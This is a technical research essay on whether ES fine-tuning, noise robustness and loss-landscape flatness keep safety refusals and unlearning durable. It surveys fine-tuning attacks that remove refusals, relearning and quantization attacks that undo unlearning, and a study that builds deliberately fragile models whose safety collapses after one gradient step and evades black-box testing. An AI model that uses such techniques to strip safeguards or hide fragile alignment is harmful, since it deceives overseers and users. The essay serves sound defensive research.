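Distance in weight space is a poor way to compare ES with GRPO. Schweighofer and colleagues nearly eliminated forgetting with 256 copies, yet the weights moved more than ten times as far as under GRPO. Distance is more useful for comparing ES runs with each other, because it mostly measures accumulated noise.

KL divergence is an alternative that measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal proposed it as a predictor of forgetting. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. How much a model forgot depended on its KL divergence, measured on the new task, and the training method made no further difference. Models fine-tuned on the example answers that minimized KL divergence forgot even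 less than models trained with reinforcement learning.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in these experiments. Other researchers found a weaker relationship in *Retaining by Doing* (2025). The correlation across models, methods and datasets was 0.52, so KL divergence would explain only about 27% of the variation.

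ES poorly fits the rule that higher KL divergence means more forgetting. On Countdown, Schweighofer and colleagues found that ES with 30 copies caused more forgetting than GRPO, even though KL divergence was much higher under GRPO. Hoy and colleagues also measured a lower median divergence on Countdown for ES (0.20) than for GRPO (0.38) after training on that task.

A likely reason is that drift hardly affects the model's answers on the new task. If a change did affect them, it would usually change the reward, and ES would select for or against it. Gradient-based methods produce little of this drift, so the rule could hold for them but not for ES.

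Measuring KL divergence on the earlier tasks works better. On those tasks, Schweighofer and colleagues found a larger divergence under ES with 30 copies than under GRPO, especially on HellaSwag. Using more copies or anchored weight decay mostly closed the gap and also reduced forgetting. Hoy and colleagues found that training on math shifted the model's outputs on chemistry questions by a median of 0.31 under ES and 0.01 under GRPO. This measure still has limits, because Abdi and colleagues found that HellaSwag accuracy fell as KL divergence rose under ES but saw no such relationship under GRPO.

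### What may happen to refusals

None of the four studies measured refusals or any other safety behavior. Schweighofer and colleagues note this gap and leave open whether anchored weight decay would preserve safety training. The closest substitute is IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as length limits. ES improved the IFEval score, but following a length limit is very different from declining a harmful request.

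Tests of ability can't show whether a model still refuses harmful requests, because refusals can weaken while its skills remain largely intact, as in the attacks by Hossain and colleagues. Average KL divergence could also miss the change. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 50% afterward. If we count only whether it refuses, the KL divergence on those requests is about 0.64. If one in a thousand test prompts is a harmful request, these prompts add only about 0.0006 to the average.

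According to the random-walk account, an ES run that rewards only the new task will add noise of a predictable size to the weights that produce refusals. Those refusals are at greater risk in long runs with few copies and large steps. For 500 rounds at the standard settings, the typical drift is about 0.002 per weight. A developer could estimate this part of the risk in advance by adding random noise of that size to the safety-trained model and counting how many harmful requests it still refuses.

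This check would miss any effect of the reward itself. If the new task includes requests that the model tends to refuse, and a refusal earns no reward, the noisy copies that refuse less often will score better. ES will then move the model toward those copies, even with a very large population.

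## Does resistance to random noise protect against fine-tuning?

Counting refusals after adding random noise to a model's weights can estimate the damage from the random drift of a later ES run. But most fine-tuning uses backpropagation, where the gradient sets the direction of every step, so the same test may predict the damage from fine-tuning poorly.

### One sharp direction among a million

Suppose a network has a million weights, and a loss measures how far its refusals have weakened. The loss has a curvature of 100 along one direction and 0.001 along each of the others. Random noise with σ = 0.01 in each weight has a length of about 10, and by the trace formula it raises the loss by an average of (0.01²/2) × (100 + 1,000), or 0.055. A step along the direction with curvature 100 that is only a hundredth as long, 0.1, raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1², or 0.5, which is about nine times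 as much.

Now suppose that further training could flatten this network in one of two ways.

| Change to the network | Loss added by noise (σ = 0.01) | Loss added by a step of 0.1 along the sharp direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.055 | 0.5 |
| Halve the curvature of every flat direction | 0.030 | 0.5 |
| Cut the sharp curvature from 100 to 1 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

The first change would improve the result of a noise test more, but it does nothing against the chosen step. The second change would barely affect the result, although it makes the network a hundred times more resistant to that step. The smoothed objective has the same limitation, because a unit of curvature adds the same amount to it wherever it occurs. ES might still flatten the sharp direction, but only if that happens to be an easy way to reduce the total.

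In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the first calculation. They measure how much of a safety behavior is lost by the KL divergence between the original model and the changed model, on prompts where the behavior matters. A random step of length η raises this divergence by an average of η²/(2n) times the trace of the curvature, where n is the number of weights. With η = 10 and n = 1,000,000, this gives the same 0.055.

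They treat the theorem as describing what would happen if fine-tuning were random, and argue that real fine-tuning behaves differently. Part of their evidence is an earlier pruning experiment, in which removing a carefully selected 3% of a model's weights made its safety collapse, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect.

Springer and colleagues also estimated the curvature themselves, using gradients from 100 safe answers, and found that a few directions in each layer accounted for most of it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if each answer contributes one gradient, the estimate can't have more than 100 curved directions for any model. Only the steep decline in curvature among the most curved of these directions is informative.

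### Basins and cliffs

Chen, Dong and colleagues studied both kinds of direction in language models in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (2025), later published as *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2026).

Chen and colleagues found that changing a model's weights in most directions reveals a basin, which they call the most-case landscape. Inside the basin the model performs almost identically, and outside it the model loses all its capabilities. Pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text, creates a basin for basic language ability. Later training creates smaller basins inside it for specific capabilities, such as math, coding and safety. In the worst-case landscape, which follows the direction that does the most harm, performance falls more like it would off a cliff.

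Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Chen and colleagues compared benign, normal and adversarial fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B. They argue that benign fine-tuning should preserve earlier capabilities if it stays within the basin. Adversarial fine-tuning moved the weights in nearly the worst direction, so capabilities degraded quickly.

The existence of a safety basin is evidence against a simple link between noise resistance and durability. Models trained with ordinary gradient methods already tolerate random noise, yet similar models can lose their refusals after very little fine-tuning, as Guo and colleagues found with 100 Alpaca examples. Having a basin isn't enough, but a wider one might help, and Chen and colleagues proved a bound on how much.

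### A guarantee over short distances

Let a model's score be a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful requests it refuses. Let p be the average score of its noisy copies at perturbation scale σ. Fine-tuning then moves the weights a distance D in any direction at all. The average score of noisy copies around the new weights is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ).

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The reasoning has three steps.

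1. The noisy copies around the old weights and those around the new weights form two identical clouds, whose centers are a distance D apart. The clouds differ only along the line that joins the centers.
2. In the worst case, every copy on the near side of a flat boundary across that line scores 1, and every copy beyond it scores 0. If 90% of the original copies score 1, the boundary is 1.28σ from the old center.
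3. Moving a distance D toward the boundary leaves a gap of 1.28σ − D. The share of copies that still score 1 is Φ(1.28 − D/σ).

This bound is the most direct theoretical link between ES and durability. If the reward is the refusal rate, p is the smoothed objective that ES raises. The bound also holds when an attacker chooses the worst possible direction.

The guarantee covers only very short distances. With σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, it falls to one half at D ≈ 0.0038. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion weights, so the noise vector has a length of about 260, which is 68,000 times that distance. Chen and colleagues give σ as 0.003 in their main text and 0.03 in an appendix, so the table shows both.

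| Distance moved, D | Guaranteed score, σ = 0.003 | Guaranteed score, σ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 83% | 89% |
| 0.003 | 61% | 88% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 83% |
| 0.1 | Practically 0 | 2% |
| 1 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

The smaller figure is more plausible for a model of this size, since noise of 0.03 would be larger than a typical weight.

Real fine-tuning moves weights much further than either column covers. GRPO moves weights very little, but when Hoy and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-4B on one task, the weights still moved a distance of 1.00. That is about 260 times the distance at which the guarantee reaches one half for σ = 0.003. Rounding seven billion weights of typical size 0.017 to a common 16-bit format moves them even further, by a total of roughly 2 or 3.

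Better training can't close a gap of this size. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.999 extends the halfway distance only from 0.0038 to 0.0093. Guaranteeing a score of one half at D = 1 with p = 0.9 would require σ = 0.78, about 45 times the size of a typical weight. Noise that large would almost certainly destroy the model.

A network can keep its behavior even when the guarantee fails. Language models still work after their weights are rounded, and benign fine-tuning often leaves refusals intact far beyond D = 0.0038. The bound assumes the worst arrangement of good and bad weights consistent with p, and real networks may not be arranged that way. But the worst arrangement reaches the bound exactly, so a proof that relies only on p and σ can't improve on it. A useful guarantee would need to use another fact about the network, such as how its curvature is distributed.

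### The model that people actually use

The bound's second limitation is that it covers the average noisy copy, not the noiseless model that a developer deploys. The deployed weights could sit in a small region where the model fails to refuse, surrounded by noisy copies that do refuse, much as ES settled in the middle of the pit in the toy problem by Lehman and colleagues. Fine-tuning could also move the model into such a region while hardly changing the average around it.

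In principle, the guarantee would apply if whoever ran the model added fresh noise to its weights for each request. A cooperative customer might agree to this even though it would make the outputs somewhat worse, but someone who had downloaded the weights to remove the refusals would leave the noise out.

### Training on noisy weights

If wide basins are useful, developers can try to widen them. Chen and colleagues trained a model the size of GPT-2 with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.01) in its weights, then fine-tuned it on Alpaca. They compared this with SAM and with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They computed gradients at the noisy weights by backpropagation, which ES doesn't use, so the experiment tests the smoothed objective without the random drift that ES adds.

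They report that basins can be enlarged about fivefold. If a model tolerated noise of 0.015 instead of 0.003, with p still at 0.9, the distance at which the guarantee falls to one half would rise from 0.0038 to 0.019. That is still only a fiftieth of the distance GRPO moved Qwen3-4B.

Movement along the fine-tuning direction is measured in units 100 times smaller than those used for random noise, so a model that appears equally robust to both has withstood a much shorter movement along the fine-tuning direction.

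The experiment also leaves the question about alignment mostly open. The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million weights, around a sixtieth as many as Qwen2.5-7B, and Chen and colleagues found that larger models tolerate more noise. Alpaca is an ordinary instruction dataset rather than an attack. The noise was also added during pre-training, where it protects whatever the model learns from its text, rather than while teaching a pre-trained model to refuse.

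### When fine-tuning bends toward sharp directions

One argument for noise tests is that most fine-tuning has nothing to do with safety. In a model with billions of parameters, the direction that improves math should be almost perpendicular to the few directions that control refusals. Fine-tuning on math would then affect refusals almost as random noise would, and noise would be a fair test of whether they survive it.

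Springer and colleagues accept that the first step may be nearly perpendicular, but argue that later steps need not be. An example with two weights shows how this can happen. Let x be a weight that helps with the new task and y a weight that controls refusals, both starting at 0. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is −x − xy and the safety loss is 50y², which has a curvature of 100.

At the start, the slope of the fine-tuning loss along y is zero, so training changes only x. Once x is above 0, raising y also lowers the fine-tuning loss, so training starts to increase y too. If t is the training time (the number of steps multiplied by a small learning rate), y grows roughly as t²/2. The safety loss depends on the square of y, so it grows roughly as the fourth power of t. It is about 0.001 at t = 0.1, 0.02 at t = 0.2 and 0.33 at t = 0.4.

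Springer and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in larger networks under three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition. The safety behavior must depend on a few sharply curved directions, the first fine-tuning step must nearly avoid those directions, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must bend the path toward them. The proof covers only the early part of training and assumes the model starts out optimal for the safety behavior. They also conclude that blocking movement in the sensitive directions at the start won't be enough unless the developer keeps updating which directions to block.

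If they are right, flatness doesn't delay damage by much. In the two-weight example, reducing the safety curvature from 100 to 25 delays any given amount of damage by a factor of only about 1.4, the fourth root of 4. A hundredfold reduction delays it by a factor of about 3.2. Adding noise to the starting weights also doesn't test the third condition, which depends on the new task.

Their experiments support part of this account. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had a language model rate the harmfulness of the models' answers to 520 harmful requests. They also calculated an overlap score, which measures how far the weights moved in directions that matter for safe answers. When they fine-tuned all the weights, this score mostly separated harmless datasets, such as math problems, from damaging ones, such as bad medical advice. One exception was a set of 100 Alpaca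 examples chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. This set damaged safety, but its overlap score was similar to those of the harmless datasets. When they used low-rank adapters, they found no clear relationship between overlap and harm.

These results are good evidence that direction matters, but much weaker evidence for bending, because the overlap score uses only the total change in the weights. A run that moved toward the sensitive directions from the first step would score just as high as one that curved toward them later. Springer and colleagues didn't measure the bending because the calculation would have required too much computation.

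The timing in other experiments doesn't fit the fourth-power law especially well either. In the runs by Cao and colleagues that weakened refusals, most of the rise in compliance came in the first 50 steps, whereas growth with the fourth power of time would start slowly and accelerate. The law might still hold within the first few steps, but much of the damage in those runs could equally have come from fine-tuning that affected refusals right away.

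When a customer fine-tunes a model with ES, nearly all the distance the weights move is random drift. Robustness to noise should therefore protect refusals better than it would if the customer used backpropagation, as long as the reward doesn't favor complying with harmful requests.

### Flatness can change while the behavior stays the same

A network can often compute the same function with different weights. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this fact to argue against the idea that flat solutions generalize better to new data. They studied networks of rectifiers, units that pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying all the weights going into a layer of such a network by a positive number α, and dividing all the weights coming out by α, leaves every output the same.

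The curvature falls by a factor of α² for the incoming weights and rises by the same factor for the outgoing ones. Any solution with nonzero curvature therefore has an equivalent whose trace and largest curvature are arbitrarily large.

The worst-case sharpness that SAM reduces has the same defect. One can shrink a layer's incoming weights until their norm is less than ρ, the distance SAM searches, and enlarge the outgoing weights to compensate. A perturbation within that distance can then set all the incoming weights to zero, erasing what the layer computed. Measuring a basin by its total volume instead makes all solutions equally flat, because the equivalent weights extend without limit and give every solution a connected region of infinite volume.

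This is a strong objection for generalization, because how well a network handles new data depends only on its function. But durability also depends on how the next update changes the weights. For example, the model that multiplies two weights, y and z, behaves identically at y = z = 1 and at y = 10, z = 0.1, although the second point is far sharper. Suppose someone fine-tunes it toward an output of 0, with the loss (yz)²/2 and a learning rate of 0.01. The output, initially 1, falls to 0.98 after one step from the first point and to 0 after one step from the second.

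So flatness can affect durability even when it makes no difference to behavior at release. ES with a fixed σ tends to balance the weights, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, and that could slow an ordinary fine-tuning run. But an attacker can easily remove this protection. With a learning rate of 1 instead of 0.01, a single step from y = z = 1 also takes the output to 0. An attacker could also rescale the layers before starting, without reducing the model's abilities. Flatness of this kind may therefore help against a customer who uses default settings but do very little against someone who tunes the attack.

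### Attempts to repair the measure

One reply to Dinh and colleagues is to define flatness so that rescaling can't change it, as in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). A simple way to do this in the two-weight model is to multiply each weight's curvature by the square of that weight and add the results. The total is then 2 at both points. This amounts to testing the network with noise proportional to each weight's size.

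The corrected measure can miss differences that matter for durability. It rates the two points as equally flat, yet one step at a learning rate of 0.01 had completely different effects on them. The uncorrected measure is therefore a better guide to fine-tuning with a single fixed learning rate, though the corrected one is better when an attacker adjusts the learning rate for each layer.

Even a sharpness measure that handles rescaling may not track the behavior people care about. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that both sharp and flat models can generalize perfectly on synthetic tasks. It suggests looking at the function the network has learned, since some tasks may require a sharper solution. Similarly, a model that must distinguish a question about household chemicals from a request for poison may need sharper boundaries than one that refuses both.

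Another approach is to flatten the loss in the directions an attacker's fine-tuning would move the weights. *Antibody* (2026), for example, describes a defense that flattens the loss on harmful examples, rather than making the loss landscape flat to random noise.

### Why testing the released model isn't enough

Different weights can produce the same behavior, which also limits what anyone can learn by questioning a model. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) call a model aligned if it never gives an answer from a list of forbidden ones, and robust to a dataset if it stays aligned after one gradient step on that data, whatever the size of the step. This is a minimal requirement, because a model that fails after one step is unlikely to stay aligned through a long fine-tuning run.

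They prove that no black-box test, meaning a test that looks only at inputs and outputs, can certify this kind of robustness. The result holds under mild technical conditions for any list of forbidden answers and any dataset, even with unlimited questions. The proof generalizes the rescaling trick:

1. Take two adjacent weight matrices whose combined effect is the product W₂W₁.
2. Replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix. The product is still W₂W₁, so every answer is the same as before.
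3. The gradients do depend on A. Choose A so that one step on the given dataset makes the model produce a forbidden answer.

A wider layer allows more freedom in choosing A. In a two-page summary of the work, Bakman and colleagues say that a single step can release up to w − 1 forbidden answers, where w is the width of the layer.

To see whether language models can hide behavior in this way, Bakman and colleagues trained fragile versions of two chat models. The training objective rewarded safe answers at the current weights and harmful answers at the weights that would result from one step on 32 Alpaca examples. The table shows the percentage of safe answers on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, before and after a single step on various harmless datasets, including Dolly, another set of everyday instructions.

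| Model | Before | Same 32 Alpaca examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Fragile Llama-3.2-3B | 95.4 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.2 | 80.9 | 85.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Fragile Mistral-7B | 94.8 | 4.4 | 23.2 | 8.0 | 85.3 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral model looked safer than the original. The same method worked for other behaviors. One fragile Llama model answered 54.9% of trivia questions correctly before the step and 6.2% after it. Before the step, another revealed none of the information it was supposed to have forgotten, but afterward it revealed all of it. The method worked with step sizes of 0.001 and 0.0001 but failed with 0.00001.

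Bakman and colleagues built these models to be fragile, and they don't claim that normal training produces such extreme fragility. The original models in the table changed only a little after one step. The theorem's construction requires the fragile models to behave exactly like the originals, but the fragile language models didn't, so a thorough enough set of questions might have told them apart. Bakman and colleagues reply that a dishonest developer could add any known test to the training data.

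For ES, the theorem means a high refusal rate at release can't show that the refusals are durable, however many requests the testers try. The theorem doesn't rule out detecting fragility with a noise test, because that test changes the weights instead of only checking the model's responses. A noise test would expose the fragile version of the two-weight model, since a small change in z has a large effect when y is 10. But it could easily miss a single sharp direction among billions. Bakman and colleagues didn't try a noise test on their fragile models.

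They conclude that certification has to examine the weights, the update rule or the model's behavior after an update. The most practical option is to fine-tune a copy of the model and test it again, but the result depends heavily on the data. A developer who checked the fragile Llama model by fine-tuning it for one step on math problems would have found that 92.3% of its answers were still safe.

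## Is unlearning harder to reverse when the optimizer perturbs the weights?

Researchers who study unlearning routinely fine-tune the unlearned model to see how much of the removed knowledge returns. This makes unlearning a convenient test of the conjecture about ES, because they can train toward one objective with several optimizers, tamper with every model in the same way and compare how well the unlearning holds. Lang and colleagues ran this comparison using another zeroth-order method and gradient descent on a smoothed loss, though not ES itself.

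### One objective, several optimizers

Unlearning usually minimizes a forget loss, which falls as the model loses the unwanted material, plus a retain loss, which stays low if the model still handles material it should keep. The simplest forget loss, gradient difference (GradDiff), rewards errors on the unwanted text. Nothing limits how far it can push, so it can wreck the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) instead minimizes

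(2/β) log(1 + r^β),

where r is the probability the model assigns to an unwanted passage divided by the probability the original model assigned to it. The push against the passage is proportional to 2r^β/(1 + r^β). With β = 0.1, the value Lang and colleagues used, this is 1 at the start and about 0.18 once the passage has become ten billion times less likely, so the pressure fades as unlearning succeeds.

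Lang and colleagues hypothesized that unlearning is more robust when the optimizer is "downgraded" to one that uses less information. They ranked Sophia highest because it estimates the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Adam, the usual choice, uses the slope and adapts the step size for each weight. 8-bit Adam and 1-bit Adam use coarser versions of Adam's update, and the 1-bit version keeps only whether each weight should rise or fall. SignSGD keeps only the direction for each weight from the plain gradient. Zeroth-order optimization ranks lowest because it uses only values of the loss.

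Most of their tests used MUSE, a benchmark in which one model has to forget the Harry Potter books and another has to forget a set of BBC News articles. MUSE measures how closely a model can continue passages from the unwanted text (verbatim recall), how well it answers questions about that text, and how well it answers questions about material it should keep.

### What rounding the weights brings back

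The first kind of tampering was quantization to four bits, which leaves 16 possible values for each weight within a group. The table shows scores out of 100 for the Harry Potter task with NPO.

| Optimizer | Verbatim recall, before → after rounding | Unwanted knowledge, before tampering | Retained knowledge, before tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
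| Adam | 0 → 48.5 | 0 | 53.7 |
| 1-bit Adam | 0 → 30.7 | 0 | 35.9 |
| SignSGD | 0 → 15.6 | 0 | 44.5 |
| Gradient descent on a smoothed loss | 0 → 34.5 | 0 | 54.6 |
| SAM | 0 → 30.0 | 0 | 35.2 |
| Zeroth-order | 20.7 → 16.2 | 23.9 | 36.6 |
| Hybrid of Adam and zeroth-order | 0 → 0 | 0 | 54.8 |

After Adam removed the books completely, rounding restored more than half of the recall that the rounded original model had. On the news articles, rounding restored nearly all of the recall, raising it from 0.9 to 34.0, compared with 34.2 for the rounded original. Sophia did even worse than Adam, as expected from the ranking.

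These differences may reflect how far unlearning moved the weights rather than flatness, because quantization is sensitive to both. Suppose the 16 values are 0.007 apart. If unlearning moves each weight by 0.0005, about as far as 50 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.00001 could, only about 7% of the weights will round to a different value than before unlearning. More changes will survive rounding if an optimizer moves the weights further, whether or not it found a flat region. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work in which raising the learning rate alone made unlearning more robust to quantization.

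Another proposed explanation for 1-bit Adam is that compression acts as a "denoiser" by mapping disturbed weights onto the same discrete values. But 1-bit Adam compresses the updates, not the weights, so the final weights aren't restricted to the values that quantization uses.

### What relearning brings back

The second kind of tampering was a relearning attack, which fine-tuned the model for 100 steps on some of the text it was supposed to forget. Each cell below gives the post-attack scores for unwanted knowledge and retained knowledge, in that order.

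| Optimizer | Books, NPO | Books, GradDiff | News, NPO | News, GradDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.8 / 50.5 | 36.8 / 50.5 | 54.4 / 48.2 | 54.4 / 48.2 |
| Adam | 34.8 / 51.0 | 31.6 / 51.0 | 50.0 / 47.0 | 48.2 / 51.5 |
| 1-bit Adam | 25.8 / 52.5 | 26.1 / 51.2 | 35.3 / 41.4 | 43.1 / 36.1 |
| Smoothed loss | 23.4 / 49.9 | 27.4 / 47.9 | 46.9 / 45.7 | 52.8 / 47.9 |
| SAM | 22.5 / 46.0 | 30.4 / 50.0 | 47.6 / 42.0 | 51.3 / 47.6 |
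| Zeroth-order | 16.4 / 21.1 | 4.0 / 11.0 | 26.3 / 29.0 | 15.8 / 19.5 |
| Hybrid | 0 / 38.5 | 0 / 38.2 | 32.0 / 34.0 | 40.0 / 33.8 |

On the book data, the attack lowered the original model's score for unwanted knowledge from 59.4 to 36.8, so a model that recovered everything would score about 37, not 59. By that standard, the attack almost completely reversed Adam's unlearning with NPO.

The zeroth-order method had the lowest score for unwanted knowledge on the news task and the second lowest, after the hybrid, on the books task. In every setting, its score was lower after the attack than before it. For example, training on the Harry Potter text made the model worse at answering questions about Harry Potter.

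### Unequal starting points

A low score after relearning is evidence of durable unlearning only if the model retains other knowledge. On the books task with NPO, the attacked zeroth-order model scored 20 points below the attacked original on unwanted knowledge, but 29 points below it on knowledge it was meant to keep. With GradDiff, the gaps were 33 points on unwanted knowledge and 40 on retained knowledge. Because the model lost more retained knowledge in both cases, general damage could account for the whole result. The news task supports the method more, because the gaps there were larger for unwanted knowledge than for retained knowledge (28 against 19 points with NPO, and 39 against 29 with GradDiff).

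Before the relearning attack, the damaged NPO model for the books still had much of its general ability. It scored 44.7 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compared with 50.0 for the original model and 31.0 for the model unlearned with Adam. But it had kept less of the knowledge that the retain loss was meant to protect than the Adam model had, and its score on that knowledge fell from 36.6 to 21.1 during relearning.

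The training runs also differed in length and learning rate. On MUSE, Lang and colleagues trained with Adam for one pass through the books, or five through the news articles, at learning rates between 0.000005 and 0.00001. The zeroth-order runs lasted up to 1,000 steps at learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00005. Longer runs are normal for a method with such noisy updates, but they make it hard to tell whether any difference in results came from the optimizer or from how far the weights moved.

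Much of that movement was probably random. Dbouk, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2026), in *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, found that zeroth-order gradient estimates for language models hardly differ in size across weights, so the updates spread over the whole network. If each step moves a typical weight by about the learning rate in a random direction, 1,000 steps produce a drift of 0.0003 to 0.0016 per weight, and momentum could make it several times larger. ES fine-tuning damaged models' earlier abilities at drifts of roughly 0.001 to 0.003, so the loss of retained knowledge here is unsurprising.

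The cleanest comparison in the table is between Adam and gradient descent on the smoothed loss, using NPO on the books. Both models began with no measurable unwanted knowledge and almost equal retained knowledge (53.7 and 54.6). After relearning, the smoothed model scored 23.4 on unwanted knowledge and the Adam model scored 34.8, while their retained knowledge stayed within about a point of each other. This is good evidence that smoothing can help, though it comes from one setting and Lang and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs.

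### Was the perturbation large enough to smooth anything?

Lang and colleagues attribute the zeroth-order result partly to randomized smoothing, but they don't give the size of the perturbation. They drew directions from the unit sphere, so each random vector has length 1 however many weights it covers. Their optimizer comes from *Refining Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization at Ease* (2025), which set the perturbation size to 0.001 when fine-tuning language models through low-rank adapters.

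With seven billion weights, those two choices would change each weight by only about 0.00000001. Common 16-bit formats can't represent a change that small to a weight of typical size, so the perturbed copies would be identical to the original. With more precise arithmetic the copies would differ, but the penalty on curvature would be about seven billion times weaker than in ES with σ = 0.001. If the code instead scaled the noise so that each weight moved by 0.001, the perturbation would match that of ES and could smooth the loss noticeably. The zeroth-order runs removed somewhat more of the unwanted knowledge than of the knowledge meant to be retained, so the loss differences must have carried some information. This makes a larger perturbation more likely but doesn't establish how much larger.

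Results from the other optimizers help get around this gap. With Adam, the score for unwanted knowledge after relearning averaged 41.2 over the four settings. Gradient descent on the smoothed loss lowered it by 3.5 points, SAM by 3.2, 1-bit Adam by 8.6 and the zeroth-order method by 25.5. Accurately optimizing a smoothed loss therefore produced only a small part of the zeroth-order method's advantage, and 1-bit Adam, which never perturbs the weights, did better than either smoothing method. Noise of a different size might have changed the result for the smoothed loss, but the comparison suggests that most of the zeroth-order method's apparent durability comes from something other than smoothing.

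### Alternating Adam and zeroth-order steps

Lang and colleagues combined the two optimizers to get both effective unlearning and robustness. The hybrid alternates between N steps of Adam and N steps of the zeroth-order method, starting with Adam and always ending with the zeroth-order method. They used N = 20 for the books and N = 50 for the news articles. They compare this to a game in which the zeroth-order method leads by steering toward robust weights, and Adam follows by supplying a good starting point.

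The hybrid's strongest result in the study was on the books. With both forget losses, verbatim recall stayed at exactly 0 after quantization and unwanted knowledge stayed at exactly 0 after 100 steps of relearning, while the model kept more than half of the knowledge it was meant to retain. Setting N to 5, 20 or 100 made little difference. The ratio of Adam to zeroth-order steps mattered more. Unlearning was less robust with 20 Adam steps for every 10 zeroth-order steps, and slightly less complete with 10 Adam steps for every 20 zeroth-order steps. The hybrid did much less well on the news articles. With GradDiff, relearning raised unwanted knowledge from 25.7 to 40.0, and quantization raised verbatim recall from 9.2 to 19.0.

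The ablation suggests that the zeroth-order steps contribute something, but there are three reasons for caution. First, the hybrid's Adam steps also used the longer schedule and higher learning rates of the zeroth-order runs. In a separate test on WMDP, a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, plain Adam ran for 150 steps, while the hybrid ran for up to 400, half of them with Adam. Lang and colleagues don't include a plain Adam run with the hybrid's learning rate and number of steps, which would show how much of the benefit comes from stronger unlearning.

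Second, the model lost a lot of general ability with the hybrid. For the books with GradDiff, HellaSwag accuracy was 30.8% with the hybrid and 41.7% with Adam. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy was 24.2% with the hybrid and 33.6% with Adam. Both tests are multiple choice, usually with four options, so the hybrid wasn't much better than guessing on HellaSwag and was no better than guessing on ARC-Challenge.

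Third, a score of exactly 0 is strange. Verbatim recall measures overlap between the model's continuation and the real one, and even a model never trained on the books would get some common words right. A zero suggests that the model produces nothing, or gibberish, when it detects the subject. That behavior may last through 100 steps of fine-tuning, but it isn't the same as removing the books' content from the model.

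The results were similar on WMDP and on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. The zeroth-order method unlearned less than the others at first but lost less of its unlearning under attack, and the hybrid unlearned well and was robust to attack. On WMDP, where the attack used 40 examples of the forgotten material, the plain zeroth-order method overtook the hybrid when relearning lasted longer.

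### Unlearning with SAM

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, had already tested smoothing with models that started out nearly equal. They treat a relearning attack as a search for the small change in the weights that most increases the forget loss. SAM trains against such changes, so they applied it to the forget loss but not the retain loss.

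They also tried four other ways to smooth the forget loss. One averages the loss over three random Gaussian perturbations at a time, which makes it the most similar to ES. Another penalizes large gradients, a third penalizes rapid changes in the gradient, and the last averages the weights from several points in training. All of them used backpropagation and started from the same language model, Zephyr-7B. The table shows the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. Lower is better, and guessing gives 25%.

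| Method | Before attack | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| NPO with random smoothing | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| NPO with curvature penalty | 25% | 38% | 56% | 57% | 48% |
| NPO with gradient penalty | 27% | 39% | 56% | 57% | 57% |
| NPO with weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 55% | 60% | 57% |

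Every method began near chance, and general knowledge (MMLU accuracy) ranged only from 41% to 46%. Every smoothing method then reduced recovery in every attack. This is stronger evidence than the zeroth-order result, because differences in initial unlearning can't explain it. General damage is also an unlikely explanation, since weight averaging improved robustness and had the highest MMLU score.

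SAM, which trains against a chosen direction, did best or tied for best under every attack. This fits the argument that fine-tuning resembles a targeted change more than random noise. Random smoothing helped against short attacks, but its lead over plain NPO shrank from 11 points with 40 examples to 4 with 60. After three passes through 20 examples, the lead was 5 points. Even with SAM, 60 examples brought back most of what plain NPO lost. Smoothing therefore seems to slow relearning without preventing it.

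SAM's benefit also depended on the forget loss and the material being unlearned. With GradDiff, SAM cut accuracy after the model relearned 20 examples from 55% to 35%. A third method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activations on unwanted text toward a random direction. With RMU, SAM cut accuracy only from 61% to 58%. RMU changes three of the model's 32 layers, while an attacker can change all of them. Perturbing seven layers during training made RMU more robust than perturbing three. ES that perturbs all the weights has an advantage here over variants that search a smaller space.

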